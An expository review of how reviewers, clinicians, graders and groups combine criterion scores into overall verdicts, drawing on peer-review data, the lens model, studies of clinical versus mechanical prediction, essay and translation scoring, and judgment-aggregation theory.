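| Reviewer | Error no monotonic rule could avoid | Squared difference from the human rule |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.32 | 0.97 |
| Llama 3.1 70b | 1.14 | 5.16 |
| Human reviewers | 1.25 | – |

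The first column measures consistency. GPT-4o's overall ratings followed from its criterion scores much more closely than the human ratings did. This is partly to be expected, since one model wrote all the GPT-4o reviews, while the human reviews came from many people with their own priorities. But Llama was also a single model, and its ratings were nearly as inconsistent as those of all the human reviewers together. The second column compares the rules for turning criterion scores into an overall rating. For the same criterion scores, GPT-4o's rule typically gave a rating about 1 point away from the human rule's, and Llama's was about 2.3 points away.

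A reviewer can be consistent without judging well, since one who mechanically averaged three careless scores would have no unexplained error. GPT-4o also used only part of the criterion scale, which left it less room to be inconsistent. Kitch and Shah present the comparison as a case study and say it is not comprehensive enough for conclusions about AI reviewers. The comparison also covers only two models, both much older than the best ones now available.

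People with similar training may weigh criteria more alike. In a contest to design an arm for Astrobee, a free-flying NASA robot, evaluators rated proposals for novelty, feasibility and overall quality. The unavoidable error was 0.41 for evaluators with expertise in both robotics and aerospace, and 0.85 for all evaluators. Kitch and Shah take this to mean that shared expertise brings shared preferences. However, the first group supplied only 89 evaluations, and the two seven-point criteria allow 49 combinations of scores. A flexible rule can closely fit so few evaluations even if the evaluators have little in common, so the small sample may explain part of the difference.

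### Commensuration bias

Lee's 2015 paper examines how commensuration bias, the variation in how reviewers weigh criteria, affects a whole field. *Loss Functions, Axioms, and Peer Review* gives the example of a handful of reviewers who reject a highly novel paper because they consider extensive experiments far more important than novelty. Each reviewer's priorities may be defensible, but together they block a paper that most of the community would have welcomed.

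One remedy is to tell reviewers what rule to use. The organizers of a 2013 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) wanted exciting but imperfect papers to beat safe but solid ones. They asked reviewers to score each paper from 1 to 6 on eight criteria and gave them detailed instructions for turning the scores into a recommendation. A paper deserved a "strong accept" if it had a 5 or 6 on any criterion and no 1s. By this rule, a clearly written paper could earn the top recommendation even if it was below average in every other way, but many reviewers ignored the instructions.

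Noothigattu, Shah and Procaccia propose learning from the reviewers how to combine criterion scores into an overall score. Their method finds the monotonic function f that minimizes the sum of |y − f(x)| over all reviews, where x is a review's criterion scores and y is its overall score. The function then gives each review a new overall score. They chose absolute differences over squared ones partly to discourage exaggeration. Suppose two reviewers give a paper 1 and 0. Minimizing squared differences gives 0.5, and the first reviewer could raise the result to 1, their real opinion, by reporting 2. With absolute differences, and ties going to the lower value, the result is 0 whether the first reviewer reports 1 or 2.

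They applied the method to 9,197 reviews from the 2017 International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence. Technical quality and significance had strong, roughly linear effects on the overall score. Writing and relevance mattered only when they were very bad or excellent. If the conference had used the learned scores to choose the same number of papers, 79.2% of the papers it accepted would still have been accepted.

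Barceló, Duarte and colleagues (2022), in *No Agreement Without Loss*, doubt that anyone should use the method in practice. The proof that the method resists exaggeration and has two other desirable properties assumes that everyone reviews every paper and gives it the same criterion scores, so that reviewers disagree only about how to weigh them. They show that under this assumption the criterion scores don't affect the result, and each paper gets the median of its overall ratings. A median can also miss differences that most people would want to count. For example, ratings of 8, 8, 3 and 8 give the same result as 8, 8, 9 and 8.

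The method still runs when reviewers disagree about the criteria, as they do in practice, but it no longer protects against dishonest reviewers. Barceló and colleagues prove that a dishonest reviewer could then gain a lot from an arbitrarily small false report. This is a serious objection to replacing reviewers' scores automatically. It matters less if organizers only use the method to choose which reviews to reread, as AAAI did in 2022.

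Kitch and Shah estimated how decisions at ICLR 2026 would change if each given rating were replaced with the one that the common rule implied. They used a simplified version of the conference that accepts the papers with the highest average ratings, up to the actual acceptance rate of 29%. The replacement changed 16% of decisions. If the number of accepted papers stays the same, half of those changes are from acceptance to rejection, so more than a quarter of the accepted papers would be rejected.

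Most of the gaps behind this result were under one point, but they had a large effect because many papers sit close to the threshold. Kitch and Shah estimate that about 30% of decisions would change if one randomly chosen reviewer of each paper moved their rating by a single step. Rounding probably also accounts for some of the 16%. Senior reviewers called area chairs make the actual decisions, and they do not simply apply a cutoff.

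A more basic objection to calling the whole gap a bias is that an overall rating may reflect concerns the criteria don't cover. ICLR's form asked for scores on soundness, presentation and contribution. A reviewer who suspected that the authors had copied another paper's figures, or collected data without consent, might have found no suitable criterion and lowered the overall rating instead. The common rule would treat that rating as a deviation and replace it with a higher one, so the scores would no longer reflect the suspicion. Kitch and Shah's measure can't distinguish such concerns from unusual weights on the listed criteria.

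Fitting a separate rule to each reviewer would help identify personal weights, but Noothigattu, Shah and Procaccia rejected this approach because each person reviews too few papers. They suggest that a conference could instead learn separate rules for groups such as theoretical and applied researchers. Kitch and Shah suggest adding the written comments to the prediction. If a comment explains why a rating is lower than predicted, the gap is at least partly due to a reason that the criterion scores missed. This would not show whether the remaining deviations predict later outcomes.

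Replacing reviewers' ratings with those implied by a common rule would remove the effects of unusual weights, but it would also erase low ratings based on real problems, which are useful to an editor. It is safer to ask a reviewer why their rating differs from the implied one.

### How NIH limits the weighing

NIH's *Additional Scoring Guidance for Research Applications* (2013) listed five criteria (significance, investigator, innovation, approach and environment) and told grant reviewers to weight them by their own judgment. NIH now decides part of the weighting in advance.

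The current framework groups the five criteria into three factors: the importance of the research, its rigor and feasibility, and the team's expertise and resources. Reviewers score the first two and the overall impact on a scale from 1 (exceptional) to 9 (poor). They rate the third only as appropriate or as needing something more.

NIH's *Cheat Sheet Reviewer Guide* calls importance the main driver of overall impact. Because 1 is the best score, the limit that importance sets in NIH training is

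overall impact score ≥ importance score

Rigor, expertise and resources can leave the overall score at this limit or make it worse. Suppose one application gets 1 for importance and 5 for rigor, and another gets the reverse. An equal-weight average gives both a 3, and a strict minimum rule, under which the worst factor decides, gives both a 5. Under NIH's instructions, the second application can't do better than 5, while the first could in principle receive anything from 1 to 9. The reviewer decides how much the moderate rigor should worsen the first application's score.

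The overall score includes a judgment that the factor scores lack, mainly about how much damage the weaknesses do. Some considerations get no weight. For example, reviewers assess the proposed budget, but it must not affect the impact score.

NIH also bars reviewers from commenting on a team's expertise and resources if they find them appropriate, because it considers praise for investigators a source of bias. This keeps reputations out of the critique, but they may still affect the score. A reviewer impressed by a famous laboratory could be more lenient about a weak method, and the critique would not show why. AAAI's experience in 2013 suggests that reviewers may not follow instructions about weighing, although NIH's limit should be easier to apply than a rule for eight criteria because it requires only a single comparison.

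### A rubric based on multiplication

Cooper and colleagues' dataset contains 951 rated critiques of 442 texts on subjects such as ethics, politics and AI safety, and language models wrote about half of them. Raters score six aspects of each critique from 0 to 1 and then give an overall score. They start from centrality multiplied by strength, which estimates how much of the original argument the critique refutes, and then adjust for insight, clarity, errors and irrelevant material. According to the rubric, insight and good writing might raise a middling critique from 0.5 to 0.6, while a perfect refutation in confused and mistaken prose might get 0.5 instead of 1.

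Four people rated the critique mentioned earlier, which argues that approval voting also forces voters to think strategically. The table compares their overall scores with the average and the product of their scores for centrality and strength.

| Rater | Centrality | Strength | Average | Product | Overall score given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.59 | 0.34 | 0.35 |
| Second | 0.34 | 0.94 | 0.64 | 0.32 | 0.35 |
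| Third | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.28 | 0.27 |
| Fourth | 0.33 | 0.63 | 0.48 | 0.21 | 0.29 |

The four raters' strength scores range from 0.55 to 0.94, but their overall scores range only from 0.27 to 0.35, fairly close to the products. The average is much too high for all four.

Another example shows why adding up the aspect scores would be a mistake for this task. One argument is meant to derive a moral conclusion from purely factual premises. Its first premise is that Aunt Dahlia believes Bertie ought to marry Madeline, and its second is that all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true. One critique objects that the first premise already contains an "ought". This is wrong, because the premise only reports what someone believes. Three raters gave the critique full marks for centrality and clarity, but scored its strength at 0, 0 and 0.10. Their overall scores were 0, 0 and 0.05. An equal-weight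 average of the three aspects would have given the critique about 0.67, a good mark even though its objection fails.

Under the rubric, a critique with one sound argument and nine bad ones should get the same product of centrality and strength as the sound argument alone, because one good argument is enough to refute a claim. The bad arguments lower its score for correctness and perhaps its overall score. When a text is ambiguous, raters should mainly use the plausible reading under which the critique does worst, which is close to taking the lowest score across plausible readings. A critique that works only against a convenient reading may have missed what the author meant.

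Raters largely agree on the weighing, so most of their remaining disagreement comes from the scores being weighed. Cooper and colleagues give two examples that particularly divided raters. One critique argues that poverty restricts freedom, and the other objects to forcing neighborhoods to match a country's ethnic proportions. Every rater gave both critiques full marks for centrality, but strength scores ranged from 0.30 to 0.83 for the first and from 0.20 to 0.70 for the second. The overall scores varied almost as much. Yet each overall score was within 0.07 of that rater's own product, so the raters were weighing in nearly the same way but disagreed about how convincing the objections were.

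These are selected examples, but the project's test on 52 critiques points in the same direction. After seven to eight hours of meetings, the raters had only three large disagreements left, which were about how to interpret a text, how compelling an intuitive example was, and whether the original argument had already taken the objection into account. None was about how to weigh centrality against strength. The raters had worked together on the project and its rubric, so a larger group of strangers might apply the formula less uniformly.

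Separate scores can also show where a judgment went wrong. Claude Opus 4, an Anthropic model from 2025, scored the mistaken critique about Aunt Dahlia at 1.0 for centrality, 0.9 for strength and 0.9 overall. It applied the formula correctly, but its strength score was wrong because it accepted the claim that a premise about someone's belief contains an "ought".

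## Whether the unexplained part of an overall score is knowledge or noise

When an ICLR reviewer's rating is two points above what the common rule implies, we can't tell from the ratings alone whether the reviewer saw a merit the criteria don't cover or was in a generous mood. But if we later learn how good the papers were, we can check whether those with unexpectedly high ratings turned out better than their criterion scores suggested. Psychologists have run this kind of check since the 1960s, mostly on predictions of outcomes that later become known, such as students' grades, psychiatric diagnoses and performance at work.

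### The lens model

Their main tool is the lens model, which comes from the psychologist Egon Brunswik. A judge can't see the outcome directly and has to infer it from cues, such as an applicant's test scores. A paper's criterion scores are cues in this sense. The researcher fits one weighted sum of the cues to the judge's overall scores and another to the outcomes. Karelaia and Hogarth (2007), in *Determinants of linear judgment*, give the equation that connects the two:

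r = G·Rₑ·Rₛ + C·√(1 − Rₑ²)·√(1 − Rₛ²)

Every term is a correlation. (C is one too, and no longer stands for the critique as it did in the information formulas.)

| Term | Correlation between | What it measures | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| r | The overall scores and the outcomes | The judge's accuracy, or validity | To be worked out |
| Rₑ | The outcomes and the weighted sum that best fits them | How well the cues can predict the outcome | 0.6 |
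| Rₛ | The overall scores and the weighted sum that best fits them | How closely the judge keeps to one set of weights | 0.8 |
| G | The two weighted sums | How well the judge's weights match the best ones | 0.9 |
| C | What the two weighted sums leave unexplained in the outcomes and in the scores | Whether the judge's residual tracks the outcome | Varies |

The part of the equation before the plus sign is the accuracy a judge gets from weighing the cues, and the part after it is the residual's contribution.

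Suppose we replace the judge with the weighted sum fitted to the judge's own scores, a method psychologists call bootstrapping. This model's validity is G·Rₑ, or 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54. The judge's own validity is 0.43 + 0.48C. If C is zero, the judge's validity is only 0.43, because the weights are quite good but the residual adds pure noise. The judge is more valid than the model only when C exceeds about 0.23.

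A judge can predict outcomes less accurately than the model and still know something that the cues leave out. The cues explain 36% of the variance in outcomes here, and the residual explains a share C² of the other 64%. That is 0.6% of the total variance when C is 0.1, and 5.8% when C is 0.3. So the overall score adds information to the cues whenever C is not zero. If all the variables follow a normal distribution, it adds −½ log₂(1 − C²) bits, which is about 0.007 bits at C = 0.1 and 0.07 bits at C = 0.3.

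Someone who has both the itemized scores and the overall score can use this information without taking on all the noise by starting from the model's prediction and moving only part of the way toward the judge's score. In this example, the best fraction is about twice C. If the model predicts a 5 and the judge gave a 7, the most predictive score is 5.4 when C is 0.1 and 6.2 when C is 0.3.

| C | Validity of the judge | Validity of the judge's model | Validity of the model plus the discounted residual |
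|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.43 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| 0.1 | 0.48 | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| 0.2 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.56 |
| 0.3 | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.59 |

The gains over the model are small, and nobody can work out the right discount without outcome data from which to estimate C.

### Judges who lose to their own models

Goldberg (1970), in *Man versus Model of Man*, set out the conditions under which a model of a judge should predict better than the judge, and tested whether real clinical decisions meet them. According to Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, the 29 clinical psychologists in the study judged whether each of 861 psychiatric patients was psychotic or neurotic, using a personality test profile of 11 scores. For 26 of the 29, a weighted sum of the scores, fitted to the psychologist's own judgments, predicted the later diagnosis better than the psychologist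 did.

The models were only slightly more accurate than the psychologists, with an average validity of 0.31 against 0.28. C was above zero, meaning that the psychologists' residuals correlated positively with the part of the diagnoses that a weighted sum of the test scores couldn't predict. The models therefore left out some real knowledge along with the noise.

Camerer (1981), in *General Conditions for the Success of Bootstrapping Models*, compared results across studies and concluded that a model of the judge will improve slightly on the judge under almost any realistic conditions. Camerer therefore thought people could use such models even without outcome data. Most evaluators of papers and essays don't have such data.

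An obvious explanation is that the model keeps the judge's wisdom and removes the lapses. Dawes tested this by comparing the judges' models with weighted sums whose weights were either random or equal, and so reflected no knowledge of how much each cue matters. In both cases the researchers put the cues on a common scale and chose only the direction in which each cue should count.

| What the judges predicted | Judges | Judges' models | Random weights | Equal weights | Fitted weights, tested on new cases |
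|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Graduate students' grades (judges in Illinois) | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| The same grades (judges in Oregon) | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Later faculty ratings of graduate students | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| Values assigned to ellipses | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 | – |

The judges' models beat the judges every time, but random weights did about as well as the models on average, and equal weights did better than either. Most of the advantage therefore comes from applying any sensible weights consistently. Equal weights even beat weights fitted to real outcomes in three of the four comparisons, because fitted weights also pick up the quirks of the sample. Dawes says fitted weights need at least 15 or 20 cases per cue to do better than equal weights. The committee's 0.19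 for faculty ratings is uncertain because it rests on only 23 students.

Weights matter this little because different weighted sums of the same cues give similar results. If one reviewer counts the first of two unrelated criteria twice as much as the second, and another does the opposite, their totals still correlate at 0.80. Reviewers with quite different priorities will therefore agree on many papers, but not on enough of them when a conference has to choose among many middling papers with similar scores.

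The ellipses are a useful case because the experimenters made up their values. An ellipse's value was the sum of three products: size times eccentricity, eccentricity times grayness, and size times grayness. Although no feature counted on its own, simply adding up the three features gave a correlation of 0.97 with the true values, while people who received feedback after every trial reached 0.84. When more of each feature is better, a sum can often approximate products well, so an overall judgment may have little to add even if the criteria interact.

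Dawes knew of one published exception. Robert Libby had asked 43 bank loan officers to pick out, from five financial ratios, which 30 of 60 firms would go bankrupt within three years. The officers classified 74% of the firms correctly and their models 72%, and 77% of the officers beat their own models. But several of the ratios had very lopsided distributions, and when Goldberg rescaled them before fitting the models, 72% of the models beat their officers. The officers' advantage had therefore come largely from reading badly scaled ratios sensibly, rather than from knowledge the ratios didn't capture. The same could happen with a review form. If reviewers treat the difference between a 1 and a 2 for soundness as much more serious than the difference between a 3 and a 4, a weighted sum that treats those differences as equal will leave a residual that a better formula could recover from the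 criterion scores.

### Formulas against experts

Related studies compare experts' predictions with those of a formula that has been fitted to outcomes or given simple fixed weights. Grove, Zald and colleagues (2000), in *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, combined studies of human health and behavior and found the formulas about 10% more accurate on average. The formulas were substantially better in fewer than half of the studies (33% to 47%, depending on the analysis).

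The gap is wider for hiring and university admissions. In *Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions*, Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues (2013) gathered 25 samples in which experts and a formula had used much the same information about the same kind of candidates. The average correlation between predicted and actual job performance was 0.44 for the formulas and 0.28 for the experts. For grades, it was 0.58 for the formulas and 0.48 for the experts. The formulas led by only 0.42 to 0.36 for promotion, and under the strictest correction for overfitting their lead disappeared for two of the five outcomes studied.

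These experts knew the jobs and organizations, and many had more information about the candidates than the formula used. Yet in the uncorrected figures, they predicted better than the formula in only one of the 25 samples, where faculty ratings of 38 students had a correlation of 0.74 with later achievement, compared with 0.54 for the formula. Kuncel and colleagues suggest that extra insight seldom helps because experts make exceptions, such as giving one applicant's work history more weight than usual after an interview. An exception like this could be shrewd, but the evidence suggests that such exceptions usually make the prediction worse.

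The formulas in these contests often depend on people for their inputs. Dawes argues that experts are much better at choosing and coding information than at combining it. In a study by Hillel Einhorn, doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, coded features of each one, and then rated the overall severity of the disease. The severity ratings had virtually no correlation with how long the patients lived, but the coded features did predict survival when a regression combined them. Severity isn't quite the same thing as survival time, so the doctors may not have been trying to rate what the study measured. Even so, the features they coded were more useful than their overall ratings for predicting how long a patient would live.

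These contests compare a formula alone with an expert alone, so we can't use them to decide whether to discard the verdict. In the worked example, the formula wins at every value of C up to 0.23. To find out whether the verdict is worth keeping, a researcher has to add it to the formula and see whether the predictions improve, which is what C measures.

### When the residual tracks the outcome

Karelaia and Hogarth collected lens model results from 78 works dating from 1954 to 2006, covering 259 judgment tasks and almost 320,000 judgments. (The journal version, *Determinants of linear judgment* (2008), covers 249 tasks.) The judges' average validity was 0.55, and models of the judges would have averaged 0.64. The mean of C was 0.05 and the median was zero. Later meta-analyses that corrected for measurement error and similar flaws also found that models predict better than the judges they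 are based on.

Kuncel and colleagues read the low values of C as a sign that expert judgment has little predictive power of its own. That is fair for the average task, but the average includes many zeros that Karelaia and Hogarth filled in for experimental papers that didn't report C. Zero was a reasonable value because the researchers in those experiments had typically generated the outcomes from the cues plus random noise, so there was nothing else for a judge to know. For the same reason, those experiments can't show whether people who judge real essays or patients notice things that a form omits.

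The averages for different kinds of judges and tasks are more informative.

| Judges or task | Tasks | C | Judges' validity | Advantage of the judges' models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | 200 | 0.03 | 0.56 | 0.11 |
| Judges with some training | 29 | 0.09 | 0.59 | 0.05 |
| Experts | 27 | 0.17 | 0.49 | 0.01 |
| Researchers supplied the cues | 211 | 0.03 | 0.55 | 0.10 |
| Judges had to find or assess the cues | 40 | 0.13 | 0.60 | 0.05 |

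The experts were almost as accurate as their own models. They were no more accurate than the novices overall, probably because they worked on harder problems, where the cues predicted less. At the experts' averages, the residual would explain a further 1.3% of the variance in outcomes, compared with about 0.03% for novices. That is modest, but the residual accounts for roughly 0.06 of the experts' validity of 0.49.

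Expertise may not explain all of this. There were only 27 such tasks, and experts are more likely to work on real problems, where they can notice things the researcher has not recorded. Karelaia and Hogarth give this explanation for the tasks in which judges had to find the cues themselves, saying that the judges relied on information the researchers had left out of their models. Peer reviewers work under the same conditions, so if a reviewer suspects that the authors copied a figure and the form has no rating for that, the residual in the reviewer's overall score should help predict the paper's quality.

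Missing cues seem a more likely explanation than subtle interactions, given how well a plain sum worked for the ellipses. The ICLR reviews support this, since a flexible rule that allowed for interactions predicted reviewers' ratings only slightly better than a weighted sum. But the lens model can't separate the two sources, because its C includes anything a weighted sum misses, and a better rule might recover some of that from the criterion scores.

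In the learning experiments, people judged better after being told how the cues related to the outcome. Telling them the outcome of each case did not measurably improve their judgments, and neither did showing them how they had weighed the cues. Karelaia and Hogarth tracked weighting, consistency and overall accuracy but did not test whether feedback raises C, so learning how earlier judgments turned out may still help experts develop useful hunches. Most reviewers and essay raters get little feedback of any kind.

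A judge can have real insight and still get a low C, because noise in the residual dilutes the correlation. If only a quarter of the residual's variance comes from something the judge noticed and the rest is passing mood, C will be half of the insight's own correlation with the unexplained part of the outcome, for example 0.1 instead of 0.2.

A positive C can also mislead if the judge's score affects the outcome. Dawes gives the example of a waiter who decides that some customers are poor tippers, serves them badly and gets a small tip. The waiter's hunches would have a high C even if they began as prejudice. Conference decisions have the same problem. A reviewer's bad mood can help get a paper rejected, and the residual will then seem to have predicted the rejection. A cleaner test uses an outcome that the score can't influence, such as a new verdict from a committee that hasn't seen the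 score.

### Scoring after itemizing

The best-known case for trusting a final impression is in the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011). As a young officer in the Israeli army in the 1950s, Kahneman had to improve the interviews that assessed recruits' fitness for combat duty. The interviewers' general impressions of recruits had been nearly useless. He told them to take six traits one at a time, asking factual questions about each and scoring it before moving on. A formula would then combine the scores. The interviewers complained that he was turning them into robots, so he let them finish by closing their eyes, imagining the recruit as a soldier and giving a score from 1 to 5.

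The sum of the six trait scores predicted commanders' later ratings of the soldiers' performance much better than the old interviews had. The final intuitive score did just as well as the sum, and Kahneman gave the two equal weight in the army's formula.

The intuitive score was as accurate as the sum of the six ratings, but it could still have added information, because two equally accurate measures each add something to the other unless they are perfectly correlated. If both had a validity of 0.30 and they correlated at 0.8, their average would have a validity of 0.32. Any such gain needn't have come from intuition about the whole person. It could have come from weighting the six ratings better than equally, or from asking the interviewer for another reading of the same impression, which would cancel out some of the noise. The old interviews do show that the general impression had little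 value without the six ratings before it.

Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues (2024), in *Error Span Annotation*, used the same order of work for judging machine translation, and compared the final score directly with one computed from the items. Annotators highlight every error in a translated passage and mark it as major, if it changes the meaning, or minor. Then, with the marks still in front of them, they rate the passage from 0 to 100. The computed alternative ignores that rating and uses the marks:

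computed score = −5 × (major errors) − 1 × (minor errors)

Two separate groups, one of eight bilingual speakers and one of ten translators, judged English-to-German translations by 12 systems and one human. Kocmi and colleagues compared these judgments with more detailed annotations of the same passages by an independent team of experts, using Kendall's tau, which measures how similarly two sets of scores rank the same items.

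| Annotators | Agreement of the given score with the experts | Agreement of the score computed from the marks |
|---|---|---|
| Bilingual speakers | 0.227 | 0.170 |
| Translators | 0.250 | 0.236 |

The given score did better in both groups, though only slightly among the translators. Comparing against the experts' scores should have favored the formula, if anything, because those scores also came from marked errors. The given scores were also better at ranking the translation systems.

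Some of the advantage comes from weighing errors more sensibly than the formula does. One system translated "I've entered the burrata dimension" with a German verb for entering data. This mistake also produced the wrong auxiliary verb, so the annotator marked two places, and the formula would count the same mistake twice. The formula also penalizes length. Repeating a text that has two major errors lowers its score from −10 to −20, although the translation is no worse. A better formula could capture this part of the residual, which isn't hidden knowledge about the translation.

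Another part does seem to reflect faults that the annotators noticed but didn't mark. To check whether annotators were paying attention, Kocmi and colleagues planted serious errors by replacing part of a translation with random words. Annotators gave the damaged version a lower score than the original in 86% of cases, but marked more errors in it in only 54%. That gap overstates the score's advantage, because two versions can easily have the same number of marks but hardly ever get the same score on a 100-point scale. However, annotators marked the planted error itself in only 56% of cases. Even if the score fell every time they marked it, it must also have fallen in about two-thirds of the cases where they didn't, whereas chance alone would have lowered it in at most half of them.

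The scores were still noisy. When annotators rescored the same documents two months later, the correlation between their old and new scores was 0.40. It was 0.19 for the experiment's version of the more detailed method, in which annotators also classify each error and a formula gives the score. But Kendall's tau was higher for the detailed method, at 0.207 compared with 0.149, so it isn't clear which method is more repeatable. The simpler method was faster, taking a typical annotator 34 seconds per passage instead of 49.

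WMT, the conference that runs the main yearly comparison of translation systems, adopted the method for its 2024 general task. According to *LLMs as Span Annotators* (2025), professional translators used it to judge nearly 50,000 outputs.

Kocmi and colleagues think that marking the errors first makes the overall score more reliable, but their experiment can't confirm this because none of their annotators scored passages without marking errors. The closest comparison is an older set of overall scores from other people, which agreed with the experts at 0.209. That agreement is lower than for the scores given after marking, but the difference could be due to the different annotators.

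The jam study found the opposite: students who wrote down their reasons first gave ratings further from the experts'. This may be because an annotator who finds a wrong verb has learned something about the translation, while a student who has to explain why they like a jam may have to invent a reason and can then be misled by it. If so, itemizing first should help more when the items are observations that other people could check, like the factual questions in the army interviews, than when they are guesses about the rater's own taste.

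### Checklists, global ratings and essay scores

Medical schools face the same choice when they test practical skills in simulations. An assessor may tick off a checklist of actions, such as asking about allergies, or give broader global ratings of how well the trainee performed. Ilgen and colleagues reviewed 45 studies that used both in *A systematic review of validity evidence for checklists versus global rating scales in simulation-based assessment* (2015). The two kinds of score correlated at 0.76 on average, and assessors agreed with one another about equally well on both. Global ratings were more consistent from one test station to the next, with an average reliability of 0.80 against 0.69 for checklists.

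So global ratings seem to capture something about trainees that stays the same across tasks. This could be skill that a list of actions misses, such as doing things in a sensible order or noticing when the patient is confused. It could also be a confident manner that impresses assessors at every station. We can't tell which from the consistency of the ratings, because a bias that favors the same trainee at every station increases consistency just as skill does. Many of the global scales also had several items, so they were closer to a short set of broad criterion scores than to a single overall score.

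Arkes, Shaffer and Dawes (2006), in *Comparing holistic and disaggregated ratings in the evaluation of scientific presentations*, found that raters agreed more when they rated the components of a talk separately than when they gave one holistic rating. This helps a prize committee with few judges, but it does not establish that the component ratings were more accurate. Adding up components removes most of the residual. In the worked example, this raises validity from 0.43 to 0.54 if the residual is noise but lowers it from 0.58 to 0.54 if C is 0.3, even though raters would agree more in both cases.

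This dispute has its longest history in essay scoring. In holistic scoring, raters give the whole text one mark. In analytic scoring, they mark aspects such as content, structure and style separately, then combine the marks. Bouwer, Lesterhuis and colleagues (2024) review the evidence in *Comparative approaches to the assessment of writing* and find neither method better overall. Raters who score on overall impression without a rubric disagree widely, because they have different standards and some are harsher than others. They are also influenced by the texts they have just read, so an average essay gets a better mark after several poor ones. Rubrics combined with training raise agreement to an acceptable level in both holistic and analytic scoring. However, some studies find that raters still interpret analytic criteria differently, and other researchers share Sadler's doubts about adding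 up marks for separate criteria.

Some of the noise in holistic scores comes from the scale. Raters can reduce it with benchmark rating, in which they still give the whole text one score but set it by comparing the text with a few sample texts of known quality. Bouwer and colleagues report that these scores vary less between raters than ordinary holistic scores do. They also depend less on the writing task than analytic scores do, which makes them better evidence of how well a pupil writes in general. Dependence on the task may not be a drawback for a teacher who wants to know whether one letter has a proper greeting and a clear request.

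Bouwer and colleagues also tested whether different ways of making an overall judgment produce similar scores. Fourteen university students judged 183 texts in which Belgian schoolchildren explained to an alien what a school is. Two of the students used benchmarks, and the others repeatedly picked the better of two texts. All of them had instructions to consider the same five criteria without evaluating them one by one. The two methods' scores agreed closely, which would be hard to explain if overall judgments of writing were mostly noise. But the raters all had the same list of criteria, so they may have agreed because they weighed the same features rather than because they saw qualities that the list left out.

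## Combining several raters: pooling verdicts or pooling reasons

The Belgian essay study combined its raters' overall judgments into one score for each text. An organizer could instead combine the raters' judgments on each criterion and derive a verdict from the results. The two methods can give opposite verdicts even when every rater is consistent and applies the same rule.

### Three graders and one answer

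Suppose three graders check an AI system's answer to a medical question. They all follow the rule that an answer passes only if it is both accurate and complete.

| Grader | Accurate? | Complete? | Pass? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second | Yes | No | No |
| Third | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

A supervisor who counts the verdicts will fail the answer by two votes to one. If the supervisor instead takes a vote on each criterion and then applies the rule, the answer passes, because two graders find it accurate and two find it complete. The two methods disagree because only the first grader belongs to both majorities. Philosophers call pooling verdicts the conclusion-based procedure and pooling reasons the premise-based procedure.

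The legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager drew attention to this problem in 1986 in work on courts with several judges. In their best-known example, a defendant is liable for breach of contract only if there was a valid contract and the defendant broke it. A majority of the judges may accept each point even though a majority finds the defendant not liable. Kornhauser later named this the doctrinal paradox. List (2009) notes in *The theory of judgment aggregation* that Vacca had published a similar example in 1921.

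The conflict can be even sharper with three criteria. *Aggregating sets of judgments* (List and Pettit, 2002) describes three employees deciding whether to give up a pay rise to fund a safety device. Each will agree only if the danger is serious, the device works and the loss of pay is bearable. Each employee doubts a different one of these points, so all three vote against the sacrifice. But each point has a two-to-one majority, so pooling their reasons would approve the sacrifice they all voted against.

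When an answer must meet every criterion to pass and every grader follows that rule, pooling verdicts is stricter than pooling reasons. If most graders pass an answer, those same graders must find it accurate and complete, so it also passes on the pooled reasons. But an answer can pass on the pooled reasons and still fail on the pooled verdicts. If most graders pass an answer that most of them call incomplete, the supervisor can tell that at least one grader is not following the rule.

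Numerical scores don't always create this problem. If reviewers all use the same weighted sum and the organizer takes averages, the result is the same whether the averaging or the weighting comes first. The order can matter if the overall score is the lowest of the criterion scores. Suppose one reviewer gives a paper 5 for novelty and 2 for soundness, and another gives it 2 and 5. Each reviewer's overall score is 2, so the average overall score is 2. Averaging the criterion scores first gives 3.5 for both novelty and soundness, and so an overall score of 3.5. If the organizer takes medians instead of averages, the order can matter even with a weighted sum.

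### The List–Pettit theorem

List and Pettit proved that no voting method can meet a short list of reasonable requirements. Their theorem covers any group of two or more people who make yes-or-no judgments on linked statements. These must include two basic statements, such as "the answer is accurate" and "the answer is complete", along with the statement that both are true and the statement that they are not both true. List and Pettit assume that each person's judgments are fully rational and require the same of the group's.

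| Requirement | Meaning | How a group could relax it |
|---|---|---|
| Universal domain | The method works for every possible combination of rational individual judgments | Bring members' views closer together, perhaps through discussion |
| Anonymity | It makes no difference which member holds which set of judgments | Give one person the authority to decide |
| Systematicity | The group's judgment on a statement depends only on who accepts that statement, and in the same way for every statement | Settle some statements first and derive the others from them |
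| Completeness | The group accepts either each statement or its negation | Leave some statements undecided |
| Consistency | The group never accepts both a statement and its negation | Not practical, in List and Pettit's view |
| Deductive closure | The group accepts any statement on the list that follows from those it has accepted | Not practical, in List and Pettit's view |

The three graders' verdicts show why the requirements clash. Exactly two graders accept each of the statements "the answer is accurate", "the answer is complete" and "the answer is not both accurate and complete". Anonymity means that only the number of supporters matters, and systematicity means that the same number must lead to the same result for every statement. The group therefore has to accept all three statements or reject all three. Accepting them all is a contradiction, and so is rejecting them all, because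 rejecting a statement means accepting its negation, and the answer would then be inaccurate, incomplete, and both accurate and complete.

The argument extends to larger groups. We can add graders two at a time, one who thinks the answer meets both criteria and one who thinks it meets neither. Each pair adds one supporter to each of the three statements, so the clash remains for every odd number of graders. With an even number, half may find the answer accurate and half inaccurate. These two opposite statements then have equal support, so the group must accept both or neither. Since the argument doesn't depend on majority voting, requiring two-thirds support or some other threshold can't satisfy all the requirements either.

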